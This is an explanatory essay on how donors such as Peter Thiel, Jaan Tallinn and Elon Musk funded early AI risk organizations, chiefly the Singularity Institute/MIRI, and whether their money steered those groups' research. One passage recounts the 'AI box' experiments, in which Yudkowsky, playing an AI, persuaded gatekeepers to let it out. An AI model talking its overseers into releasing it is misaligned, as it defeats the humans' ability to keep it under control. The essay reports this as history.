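# How early tech donors shaped the agendas and public image of AI risk organizations

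## Who paid for the first AI risk organizations, and how much?

AI risk organizations are nonprofits and university centres mainly concerned with catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The first of them appeared between 2000 and 2014, before the subject was well established in universities or government. Much of their early money came from the technology entrepreneurs Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and, from 2015, Elon Musk. People inside and outside these organizations still disagree about how the money affected them. It may have influenced their research, public language and political associations, or it may simply have gone to people who were already doing what the donors liked. Part of that dispute is about how much the donors gave, which is easier to establish than motives, though the records are incomplete.

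### The organizations and their vocabulary

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence is the oldest of the group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then aged 20, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a year-by-year compilation of public records. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The institute's stated purpose in its early tax returns was to build a "Friendly" AI that could improve itself. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

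Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and studied threats to humanity, including AI, until it closed in 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In March 2014, Tallinn and four others, including the physicist Max Tegmark, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which makes research grants and runs campaigns on AI and other large risks. Tallinn, one of the main donors, was therefore also a founder of two of the four organizations.

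These groups shared a vocabulary. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The Singularity Institute's older phrase "Friendly AI" meant much the same thing, with more emphasis on what would be good for humanity as a whole.

The Singularity Institute had close ties to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. In 2004 and 2005 it sponsored TransVision, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association. The rationalist community is the network around Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI and around LessWrong, the website he started in 2009. Effective altruism, a movement that came together around 2010, uses evidence and calculation to decide where donations and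 careers do the most good. Many people belonged to both the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and some later donors came from them, but Thiel's first gift predates both.

### The donors, in order of arrival

Brian and Sabine Atkins, who co-founded MIRI, were its first backers, but how much they gave is unclear. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists people and organizations that have given $5,000 or more, but only those who wish to be recognized, so the Atkinses' absence from it doesn't show how much they gave. The institute was tiny in those years. At the end of 2004 it had a balance of about $32,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of its tax returns that a prospective donor posted on LessWrong (the title is the institute's old initials).

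Thiel had made his fortune as a co-founder of PayPal and then as a venture capitalist. In December 2005 he promised to match other people's donations to the institute, up to $100,000, in a fundraising drive called the Singularity Challenge. The $100,000 limit was about three times the institute's balance a year earlier. He joined its board of advisors in February 2006, just before the drive ended. He was also interested in other radical technologies, and in September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to anti-ageing research, more than twice what MIRI credits to his foundation over the institute's history.

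Tallinn was a developer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa. In February 2011, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good intellectual rebuttal to their ideas (Karnofsky 2011). He found none and became a donor. In the winter of 2010–11, he and another entrepreneur, Edwin Evans, matched donations of up to $125,000. Evans later chaired MIRI's board, a position that neither Thiel nor Tallinn held in the years for which the returns list officers.

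Musk, who had also made his first large fortune through PayPal and by then ran Tesla and SpaceX, was the last of these donors to give. In August 2014 he publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave FLI $10 million for research grants.

### The gifts

The table below lists the main gifts in order. The entries for the matching drives come from the *Timeline*, those for the 2007 gifts from the analysis of the tax returns, and the one for Thiel's 2010 gift from what the staff told Karnofsky.

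| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2000 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Singularity Institute | Not on MIRI's list | Founders' support |
| Dec 2005 – Feb 2006 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | Up to $100,000 | Matching |
| 2007 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | $125,000 | Donation |
| 2007 | Robert F. Zahra Jr | Singularity Institute | $123,000 | Donation |
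| 2007 | Brian Cartmell | Singularity Institute | $75,000 | Donation |
| About 2010 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | About $250,000 | Donation |
| Dec 2010 – Jan 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Singularity Institute | Up to $125,000 | Matching |
| Jan 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI | $10 million | Gift for research grants |

By May 2007 Thiel had pledged $200,000, half of a $400,000 matching fund, but the analysis of the returns lists only $125,000 from him that year. He may have given the rest later, or other donors may not have given enough to trigger the full match.

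The best source for lifetime totals is MIRI's own list, last updated on 30 April 2026. MIRI credits the Thiel Foundation, Thiel's private grantmaking body, with $1,627,000 and Tallinn with $1,631,447. Each total includes "matching funds leveraged", meaning other money that the donor's contribution brought in. MIRI doesn't list those funds separately, so Thiel and Tallinn may have given less than these totals. Tallinn's total also excludes $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a later body that distributes mostly his money.

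The near-tie between Tallinn and Thiel is recent. In the November 2021 edition of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, Tallinn's total was $1,085,447 and Thiel's was already $1,627,000. That edition listed the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, while "recent" contributors were those who had given at least $500 in 2015 or later. The foundation's giving had therefore effectively stopped by the end of 2014. The donors who had overtaken Thiel by 2021, chiefly Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, arrived after 2015, so Thiel was very probably MIRI's largest donor for its first fifteen years.

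### How much of the institute's income came from Thiel?

Two measures help here. The top-donor share is the part of an organization's yearly income that comes from its largest donor. It is easy to read, but it ignores everybody else: an organization that gets half its money from one person is in a different position if the other half comes from a second person than if it comes from a thousand. The effective number of donors takes the rest into account. Write each donor's share of the donations as a fraction, square the fractions, add them up, and divide 1 by the sum:

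N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A hypothetical organization has three donors who supply 80, 15 and 5 percent of its funding. The squares of those shares are 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.665, and 1 divided by 0.665 is about 1.5. The organization's funding is therefore about as concentrated as if it had one and a half equal donors. Three donors with equal shares would give exactly 3.

One can calculate Thiel's share of the institute's revenue by dividing each grant from his foundation, which American tax law requires it to list on its yearly return (Form 990-PF), by the institute's revenue for the same year (Form 990). But the extracted figures are incomplete. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*, a page in the news organization's database of nonprofit tax returns, gives yearly totals from 2011 with no breakdown by recipient, and only scanned documents for 2005 to 2010. ProPublica's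 *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives extracted revenue figures only from 2010 onward. Scanned returns exist for the whole period, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links the institute's own back to 2000, but a public charity may withhold its donors' names from the public copy.

What remains is one year with both a gift and an income figure, and some useful limits for the others.

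| Year | Institute's revenue | Donations only | Known from Thiel | Thiel's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | No extracted figure | No extracted figure | Up to $100,000 | Unknown |
| 2007 | No extracted figure | At least $323,000 | $125,000 | At most 39% of donations |
| 2008 | No extracted figure | No extracted figure | No figure | Unknown |
| 2009 | $631,794 (gross receipts) | No extracted figure | No figure | Unknown |
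| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | About $250,000 | About 27% of revenue, 33% of donations |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | No figure | Unknown |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | No figure | Unknown |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | No figure | Unknown |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $1,237,556 | No figure | Unknown |
| 2010–14 together | $6,345,428 | $4,993,243 | At most $1,627,000 | At most 26% of revenue, 33% of donations |

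Thiel provided about 27 percent of the institute's income in 2010, based on its tax return for that year and the staff's estimate that he gave $250,000. The staff gave Karnofsky that estimate from memory in February 2011, when they also estimated that the institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. Those figures would put Thiel's share between 36 and 50 percent, but the total on the return was well above the staff's range.

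A third of donations is probably a fairer description than a share of total revenue, which makes the institute look more independent than it was. Revenue in 2010 included $158,891 from the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that the institute ran. The staff said the summit only slightly more than covered its costs, so most of that money was never available for research.

Thiel's gift made up that third, and it alone would have covered the four full-time salaries that the staff listed for Karnofsky. Those salaries, including Yudkowsky's, came to about $226,000 a year.

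Computing the exact effective number of donors (N) for 2010 would require every donor's share, but Thiel's one third is enough to give a range. No other donor gave a larger share, so the sum of the squared shares is at most one third, and N is at least 3. Thiel's share alone adds one ninth to that sum, so N is at most 9. The Singularity Institute's funding in 2010 was therefore about as concentrated as if it had come from three to nine equal donors. For 2007, the three large gifts alone give 2.9 effective donors. Including that year's smaller donations would raise the figure, though probably not by much, since the large gifts made up most of the public support according to the same analysis.

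The bottom row of the table is an upper limit, because it assumes that every dollar MIRI credits to the Thiel Foundation arrived between 2010 and 2014. Some of it very likely came earlier, so the true average should be lower, unless Thiel also made large gifts outside his foundation that the list omits. Single years could still have been well above the average. Even so, based on these numbers, Thiel looks like the largest of several supporters rather than MIRI's only source of money, and he seems to have become less dominant as the budget grew.

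The institute ended 2010 with net assets of about $440,000 against yearly expenses of $645,000. If Thiel had stopped giving and everything else had held steady, those reserves could have covered a $250,000 annual shortfall for about 21 months, which would have been uncomfortable but left time to find another donor. Thiel had much less at stake. His foundation paid out about $35.8 million for charitable purposes from 2011 to 2014, and the institute accounted for at most 4.5 percent of that, even if all his support fell in those years.

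Musk's $10 million gift to FLI was more than one and a half times the total that the Singularity Institute and MIRI had taken in over the previous five years.

### Why so few others gave

The 2011 analysis reports surprise at the institute's "heavy reliance on major donor support", rather than the expected many small donations from futurists and rationalists. The usual alternatives to individual donors were missing. AI safety was not an academic field in the 2000s, so research councils had no body of reviewers to assess an application. No government had a programme for the subject, and foundations showed little interest. Karnofsky's notes are a rare record of why one careful outsider held back.

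Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one, if it came first, would be enormously beneficial. But he doubted the institute's team, because the people who seemed best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognize as difficult, such as patents, commercial products, or publications outside philosophy. Some supporters had told him that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation when the whole future was at stake. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", the philosophers' name for being talked into anything by a large enough promised payoff, and the institute's staff said they rejected it too.

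Karnofsky's request for products conflicted with the institute's mission, because the staff feared that publishing generally useful knowledge about building advanced AI would help the wrong project finish first. He suggested that they prove themselves in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation, but they disagreed. Holding back its most marketable results on principle would make it hard for the institute to impress a grantmaker who judged by results. The staff also told him that they had no immediate plans for more funding, although a full attempt to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

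Karnofsky and Tallinn both noticed that few people offered a decisive rebuttal to the institute's arguments. Tallinn took this as a reason to give, while Karnofsky thought it might only mean that the best-qualified critics had not bothered to reply. A person spending his own fortune can act on Tallinn's reading without justifying it to a board, a review panel or the public, but most institutional funders cannot. This probably explains much of why early funding came from so few rich donors, and their small number is not in itself evidence that any of them wanted control.

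## How can a donor steer a research group, and what would prove it?

A donor can influence a research group without wanting to control it, and wanting control does not guarantee getting it. A donor steers an organization when he causes it to do something it would not otherwise have done. He selects an organization when he chooses one that already does what he likes and funds it without changing it. In both cases, he pays for work he approves of.

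### Five routes of influence

Conditions on a gift are the easiest form of influence to see. A donor can require a group to spend the money on one project or one kind of research, and donors usually put such requirements in writing. Musk, for instance, gave FLI $10 million specifically for research grants.

A donor who picks a group because he already agrees with it doesn't need to tell it what to do. Tallinn, for example, began giving to the Singularity Institute only after he had tested its ideas on other people. This kind of giving can still change a field. Suppose ten groups each have $100,000 a year, and a donor gives $900,000 to the one he agrees with. That group's share of the field's money rises from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Its views will probably get much more attention, even though nobody in any of the ten groups has changed their mind.

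Anticipation happens when staff drop a paper, a hire or a public statement because they guess it would annoy the donor, who may never learn that they considered it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter, Campos and Schiff suggest that something similar may happen among funders, because close ties with AI companies may make leading organizations less able to fund projects that look too hostile to those companies. They give no example of a rejected project, and one would be hard to find, because people rarely keep records of ideas they never proposed.

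Donors and research groups can also introduce each other to useful people. In Campos and Schiff's example, Yudkowsky introduced his group's donor, Thiel, to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor. That meeting arguably mattered more to the development of AI than anything Thiel's donations paid for directly.

Finally, the public may judge a group by its donors. Campos and Schiff cite the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and large donor, as evidence that relying on a few rich people exposes a movement to whatever those people do. A group can lose its reputation this way without changing any of its work. This counts as steering only if the group changes course to please the donor or repair the damage.

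### Resource dependence

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, gave the classic account of how outsiders gain power over an organization by controlling what it needs. They built on a 1962 article by the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A. Write B's dependence on A as D(B on A). Then A's power advantage is

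D(B on A) − D(A on B)

Dependence has no natural unit, so the formula is more useful for comparing relationships than for measuring one. Jaquette's university course notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list Pfeffer and Salancik's three sources of dependence. The first is the importance of the resource, which covers both its share of the organization's total inputs and whether the organization could keep going without it. The second is the supplier's discretion over who gets it. An electricity company, for example, provides something vital but has little control over its customers because it can't simply refuse to sell to them. The third is the lack of alternative suppliers.

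In 2010 the Singularity Institute depended on Thiel by all three measures: he gave about a third of its donations, he could stop whenever he liked, and few other funders cared about the subject. Its reserves gave it some protection, but it still depended on him far more than he depended on it. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory predicts that the institute would have felt real pressure to accommodate a request from Thiel, and that the pressure would have eased as other donors arrived. Dependence gives a donor the ability to control a group, but it isn't evidence that Thiel used that ability or made any requests.

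The theory also covers how organizations protect themselves. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the research, rank the options from least to most constraining: finding alternative suppliers, joining an association, forming an alliance, giving the powerful party a board seat, and merging. A board seat trades some independence for support. The Singularity Institute used a mild version of this when it made Thiel an adviser, since advisory boards don't normally govern. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*, a companion set of course notes, adds less open methods, such as restricting what a funder learns or using one funder's demands as a reason to refuse another's. A group that uses these methods may look more obedient in its letters to donors than it is.

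Davis and Cobb point out that the theory's early studies of mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and that a pattern among groups need not hold for their members. They cite a 1950 finding that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants themselves were less literate on average. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) discusses the concern that the theory has become little more than an "appealing metaphor". Pfeffer and Salancik's own case studies were of Israeli managers and American defence contractors under government control, whose circumstances were very different from those of a charity with a handful of staff. Their theory is useful for deciding what to ask about a donor, but it can't establish what any particular donor did.

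### The channelling thesis

The channelling thesis holds that money from foundations and other elite patrons pushes a movement toward professional, moderate forms. It concerns movements rather than single organizations. The sociologists Jenkins and Eckert examined it in 1986 for the American civil rights movement. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of sociology lecture slides, they combined newspaper data on the movement's activities with funding data to study whether outside money had helped start the movement and whether elite funders had then co-opted or channelled it. The mobilization came before the outside money, so the patrons were responding to an existing movement.

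The slides also chart the income of seven civil rights organizations from the 1950s to 1970, and attribute increased funding for moderates to militancy by radicals. If so, patrons could have channelled the movement through selection alone, making it more moderate as a whole by helping the moderates grow, without persuading any radicals.

Minkoff (1995) distinguishes social protest, which works outside established institutions, from institutional advocacy, which uses routine institutional means. Her examples are the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee for protest and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for advocacy. Under channelling, groups should shift from protest to advocacy, but the early AI risk organizations hardly protested to begin with. Campos and Schiff trace them to elite and intellectual circles that treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem.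 The nearest equivalent of moderation would be fewer grand claims about the singularity, more academic papers and credentialed staff, and research topics that mainstream computer scientists recognized.

The thesis should also apply to some donors more than others. A foundation whose staff must justify each grant has reasons to prefer respectable applicants, while a rich enthusiast spending his own money may like a group because it is radical. Thiel, who was also funding anti-ageing research, had no obvious reason to want the Singularity Institute to be less radical. If channelling happened in this field, it more likely started with Open Philanthropy, a professionally staffed grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

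### What scholars have found about this field

Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power in 2015 and 2016, away from the circle around MIRI and toward people from the effective altruism movement. The newcomers thought AI safety was less difficult than MIRI did and expected AI to improve gradually rather than in a sudden jump, which made it reasonable to study existing systems and learn along the way. Campos and Schiff identify three central figures: the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led the safety team at the AI company OpenAI for a time, and Karnofsky, who had doubted the Singularity Institute in 2011. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which had awarded $330 million in the field by 2023, 33 times Musk's gift to FLI. According to Campos and Schiff, this money let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" across the field.

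The chapter is a narrative review of other people's writing, without interviews or a dataset of grants. It contains some errors, such as dating Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to 2013 when its own reference list gives 2014. A bigger problem is that new donors arrived at the same time as Amodei and Christiano became influential and rapid progress in machine learning gave researchers better systems to experiment on. Any of these changes could have pulled the field toward empirical work. Open Philanthropy also helped sustain MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, so it funded both sides of the disagreement.

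Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study how the field reproduces its ideas. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety form one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They draw on web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In a podcast interview, Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed said that she and her co-authors started the project in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was flowing into the field through his FTX Future Fund. Some of that money released computer science professors from teaching to do research. Ahmed said the professors thought of it as just a grant and didn't look into the ideological project behind it.

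Those professors are a useful case because a recipient who doesn't know or care what a donor believes is unlikely to anticipate the donor's wishes, but may still end up working on the donor's favourite questions. The study can't show how unusual any of this is, since its authors chose not to examine other research communities in depth, and many young fields have their own forums, prizes and career advice. The editors of the special issue that contains the paper told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's work, which is a weaker check than review by strangers.

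The third criticism comes from a 2023 article in *Science*, in which the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, complained of a "near-monoculture" in AI safety, as Campos and Schiff report. Lazar summarizes the article, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI systems together with the societies that use them. The article is an argued opinion, so it can't establish how uniform the field is.

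Some evidence points the other way. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected. In *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one researcher recalls entering the field despite knowing and disliking MIRI's approach. This is a small sample, and it comes from a field that by then had many more funders than in 2010.

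Both sides may be partly right. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes research on AI safety and research on the present harms of AI as two largely parallel tracks. People on one track can argue constantly with one another and still seldom read work from the other. Even a real monoculture would not by itself show that donors caused it, since a community that formed around the same books and websites could have become uniform before anyone funded it.

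### Why selection and steering look alike

Outsiders usually see a gift, a donor with known opinions, and a group whose work fits those opinions. The donor may have steered the group, or selected one that already agreed. If such a match appeared in nine out of ten cases of both steering and selection, observing it wouldn't change the odds between them. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other.

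Asking staff whether a donor influenced them may not settle the question. Emerson observed that people in a weak position may change their own values so that giving in hurts less, a process he called cost reduction. A researcher who sincerely says she agrees with her donor may always have agreed, or may have changed her views after he started paying her salary.

People can agree on the facts of a grant and still disagree about its effect. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say this helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. According to Campos and Schiff, defenders answer that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money slightly earlier or from somebody else, while the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. The dispute is about what OpenAI would have done without the grant, which no document can record directly.

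### Four tests

Four questions can separate the explanations, though each has weaknesses.

If a research group changed course before a donor's first gift, the gift didn't cause the change, unless the group was already trying to attract the donor. A change after the gift is weaker evidence of the donor's influence than it looks, because other events in the same years could have caused it. The most useful document is a plan written before the gift. If that plan already includes the new work, the donor probably helped pay for the change rather than causing it.

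A written restriction on a gift shows what the donor wanted, but a group can often work around it. Suppose a group planned to spend $300,000 on research and $200,000 on outreach, and a donor adds $200,000 for research only. The group can spend the gift on research, move $200,000 of its own research money to outreach, and still spend $300,000 on research. The restriction changes the group's spending only if it forces the group to spend more on research than it would have with an unrestricted gift of the same size.

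The best test of steering is probably what happened when the donor and the group wanted different things. If the group gave way, that is evidence of steering. If it went ahead and he kept paying, he either lacked control over that decision or chose not to use it. If it went ahead and he stopped paying, the group was independent enough to defy him, but others may have learned to be more careful. The test needs a record of what the donor wanted at the time. Years without conflict prove little, because the group may have agreed with him or avoided what it expected him to oppose.

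One way to test a donor's influence is to compare the group he funded with similar groups he didn't. If the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had both made the same change in the same year, a donor who funded only one of them would be a poor explanation. A change at only the group he funded would be stronger evidence of his influence. But no two of these organizations make a clean comparison, because only four existed by the end of 2014, Tallinn had helped to found two of them, and Bostrom had spent more than a decade trading ideas with people at MIRI.

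## Did Peter Thiel's money change what the Singularity Institute did?

The Singularity Institute changed direction three times. By 2004 it had turned from building a superhuman AI quickly to making one safe. Around 2006 it moved most of its effort into outreach, and in early 2013 it moved from outreach to mathematics. Thiel's first known gift came in December 2005, and his foundation's giving had effectively stopped by the end of 2014, so his money could have caused only the second and third changes. Most of these dates come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

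| Years | What the institute did | Thiel's known support |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Published designs for a Friendly AI; started and cancelled a programming language for building it | None |
| 2004–2005 | Hired its first executive director and an advocacy director; moved to the Bay Area | None until December 2005 |
| 2006 | Held the first Singularity Summit in May | Matching drive; joined the board of advisors in February |
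| 2007–2008 | Appointed Ben Goertzel as director of research; backed his OpenCog project | A gift in 2007 |
| 2009 | Started LessWrong and a visiting fellows program | No figure |
| 2010–2011 | Changed its leadership; Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011 | His largest known gift, about 2010 |
| 2012 | Held a small workshop on logic in November; sold the Summit in December | No figure for the institute; $500,000 for its former president's new company |
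| 2013 | Took the name MIRI in January; moved to mathematics | No figure |

### The turn to safety

Yudkowsky first wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Between 2000 and 2003 he concluded that this assumption was wrong. In June 2001 the institute released his *Creating Friendly AI*, about how a system could improve itself and still care about people. In 2002 he began a series of "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He succeeded with the first two gatekeepers. In 2004 he proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

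As far as anyone knows, Thiel had given nothing by then, so his money can't have caused the turn to safety. But the institute still intended to build an AI. Even after it reworded its official purpose in 2007, it aimed to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can. A donor who met the institute in 2005 could reasonably have seen it as a group that wanted powerful AI to arrive, with precautions.

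### The Singularity Summits

Yudkowsky did the institute's research alone from 2000 to 2004. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, and that remained true until early 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Of the institute's changes, this one best fits the timing of Thiel's arrival. He joined the board of advisors on 13 February 2006, and the institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI and other technologies, on 13 May.

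The institute had already started moving that way, though. It hired Tyler Emerson as executive director and Michael Anissimov as advocacy director in the spring of 2004, and it sponsored other people's futurist conferences before it ran its own. In 2005 its staff spoke at Stanford and at a life-extension conference. The institute may have moved to the Bay Area that February partly to find people like Thiel, in which case the hope of finding a rich donor influenced it before any particular rich donor did.

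Thiel's seat as an adviser probably gave him little say. When Muehlhauser became executive director, he phoned the advisers, and most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He described these calls in a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique that Karnofsky posted on LessWrong in May 2012. He didn't mention whether Thiel was one of these advisers, and a large donor can make his wishes known without being asked.

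The first Summit was a one-day event at Stanford. Later ones usually lasted two days, in the Bay Area or New York, and drew academics, entrepreneurs and futurists. The institute used them to make its ideas respectable and to find recruits. Muehlhauser's examples of success included the philosopher David Chalmers, who went on to write about the singularity, and Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member. The Summits also attracted sceptics. In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that he would attend that year and encouraged others to go, although he didn't think donating to the institute was a good use of money. In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said he valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas.

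It isn't clear how much Thiel paid toward the Summits. A passage on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, says simply that he funded the conference. The conference was covering its costs by 2010, so it could probably have survived without a subsidy, unless its revenue included sponsorship from Thiel. His money would have mattered most in the first few years, when the institute was small and losing money on a conference could have hurt it.

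Audiences at the Summits heard warnings about AI alongside much more optimistic views of technology. The speakers included Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the singularity. Karnofsky watched both and thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions rather than on the design of a Friendly AI. The 2012 programme ranged from AI safety to neuroscience and human enhancement. Many people therefore first heard of AI risk alongside other futurist ideas, which gave computer scientists who disliked those ideas an easy reason to ignore the risk.

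### How DeepMind's founders met Thiel

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, met Thiel through the Summit. He had spent a year preparing for the meeting, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed by Business Insider. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, Hassabis told him that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day.

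Thiel went on to invest about $2.25 million in DeepMind, more than MIRI credits to his foundation in its whole history. Tallinn invested later. He explained in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

In this case the institute influenced the donor. Its Summit introduced Thiel to Hassabis's AI company, and he put more money into the company than he gave the institute. This was awkward for people who worried that the wrong AI project would finish first. How much credit or blame the institute deserves depends on what Hassabis would have done otherwise. He had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, so without the Summit he would probably have found another way to reach him, and they might just have met later.

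### Goertzel, LessWrong and the visiting fellows

In September 2007 the institute made the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research. In July 2008 it joined his company, Novamente, in backing OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Google's Summer of Code program also paid for 11 interns that summer. OpenCog remained central to Goertzel's work at the institute until 2010.

OpenCog was an attempt to build general AI, and it comes closer than anything else the institute did in these years to what Thiel later said he had been paying for. It began about a year after one of his larger gifts. It also fitted badly with Yudkowsky's warnings, because its code was open source and could be used by people who took no precautions. This makes it the best candidate for a research project that Thiel's money brought about. But there seems to be no public record of Thiel asking for it, and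 the institute had wanted to build an AI since 2000, so it didn't need a donor's suggestion to hire someone who was building one.

LessWrong and the visiting fellows program, both started in 2009, had less to do with faster technology. The website taught people to notice mistakes in their own reasoning, and many of the fellows, who came for several weeks, had discovered the institute through it. In a comment on Karnofsky's critique, one person involved recalled that the program scored fellows on their LessWrong "karma" (other readers' votes) and on writing conference papers. They got no points for administrative work beyond cleaning the house and giving people lifts.

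This writing brought in new donors as well as recruits. In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction about scientific reasoning. In later surveys, at least four of MIRI's major 2013 donors named it as their first contact with the institute. Thiel's gifts had helped pay Yudkowsky's salary, and the donors Yudkowsky's writing attracted made the institute less dependent on Thiel.

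### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky's 2012 critique went much further than the doubts he had raised with the staff a year earlier. He now thought the institute's work, if it had any effect, would make a catastrophe more likely.

He objected first to the plan to prove an AI safe and then switch it on. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. The proof might contain a mistake, or it might be correct but use the wrong definition of safety, and nobody would find out by experiment until it was too late.

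His second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool like Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the route and start driving. Karnofsky saw no reason why a very intelligent system couldn't work like Google Maps, and he thought such a system could help people solve the remaining safety problems. Finally, he thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would be irrelevant to the AI people actually built.

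The institute replied that a tool could be dangerous too, and that checking one would take the same expertise as designing a Friendly agent. A commenter under the critique noted that people would get the most from such a system by following plans too complicated for them to understand, which would make their freedom to refuse less of a protection. Another, a systems administrator, said he routinely turned programs that answered questions into programs that acted on the answers, so that he wouldn't keep being interrupted. The disagreement was about whether people would turn a useful tool into an agent. Karnofsky had already considered one version of this worry in his critique, that somebody would release an agent to gain power over rivals. He thought a programmer that reckless was unlikely to use the institute's safety theory anyway.

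Karnofsky also criticized the organization for having few impressive endorsements. Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, though they had achieved little to prove it, and they spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 a former contractor had stolen $118,803, about 22 percent of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money, partly because the institute might improve if it had to.

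Karnofsky questioned whether Thiel's support was an endorsement. He had found no statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views, and he guessed that Thiel might be giving because of the Singularity Summit or to encourage ambitious technology in general. A clear public statement from Thiel would have changed Karnofsky's mind somewhat, but without one, Thiel's donations did little to persuade him.

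### Who caused the reforms?

Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and generally agreed with it. He thought Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past management, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. But the reforms began before the critique. Amy Willey Labenz, who had uncovered the theft as an intern, joined the staff in December 2009 and put several people in charge of checking the bank accounts. The institute hired a new director of development, Louie Helm, in September 2011, and Muehlhauser took over two months later. By the time Karnofsky published, they had produced a strategic plan and monthly progress updates, and he credited them for it.

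His conversation with the staff in February 2011 could have had some effect, since it came before Muehlhauser arrived. The 2012 critique probably added pressure for changes that were already under way.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much the reforms owed to money. Yudkowsky first commented that they couldn't have happened with the institute's earlier funding. Muehlhauser answered that many cost very little, and others cost less than Goertzel's research or the Berkeley apartments the institute had rented for visiting fellows. He said his method was to read what experts recommended, ask people who had solved the same problem, and do what they said.

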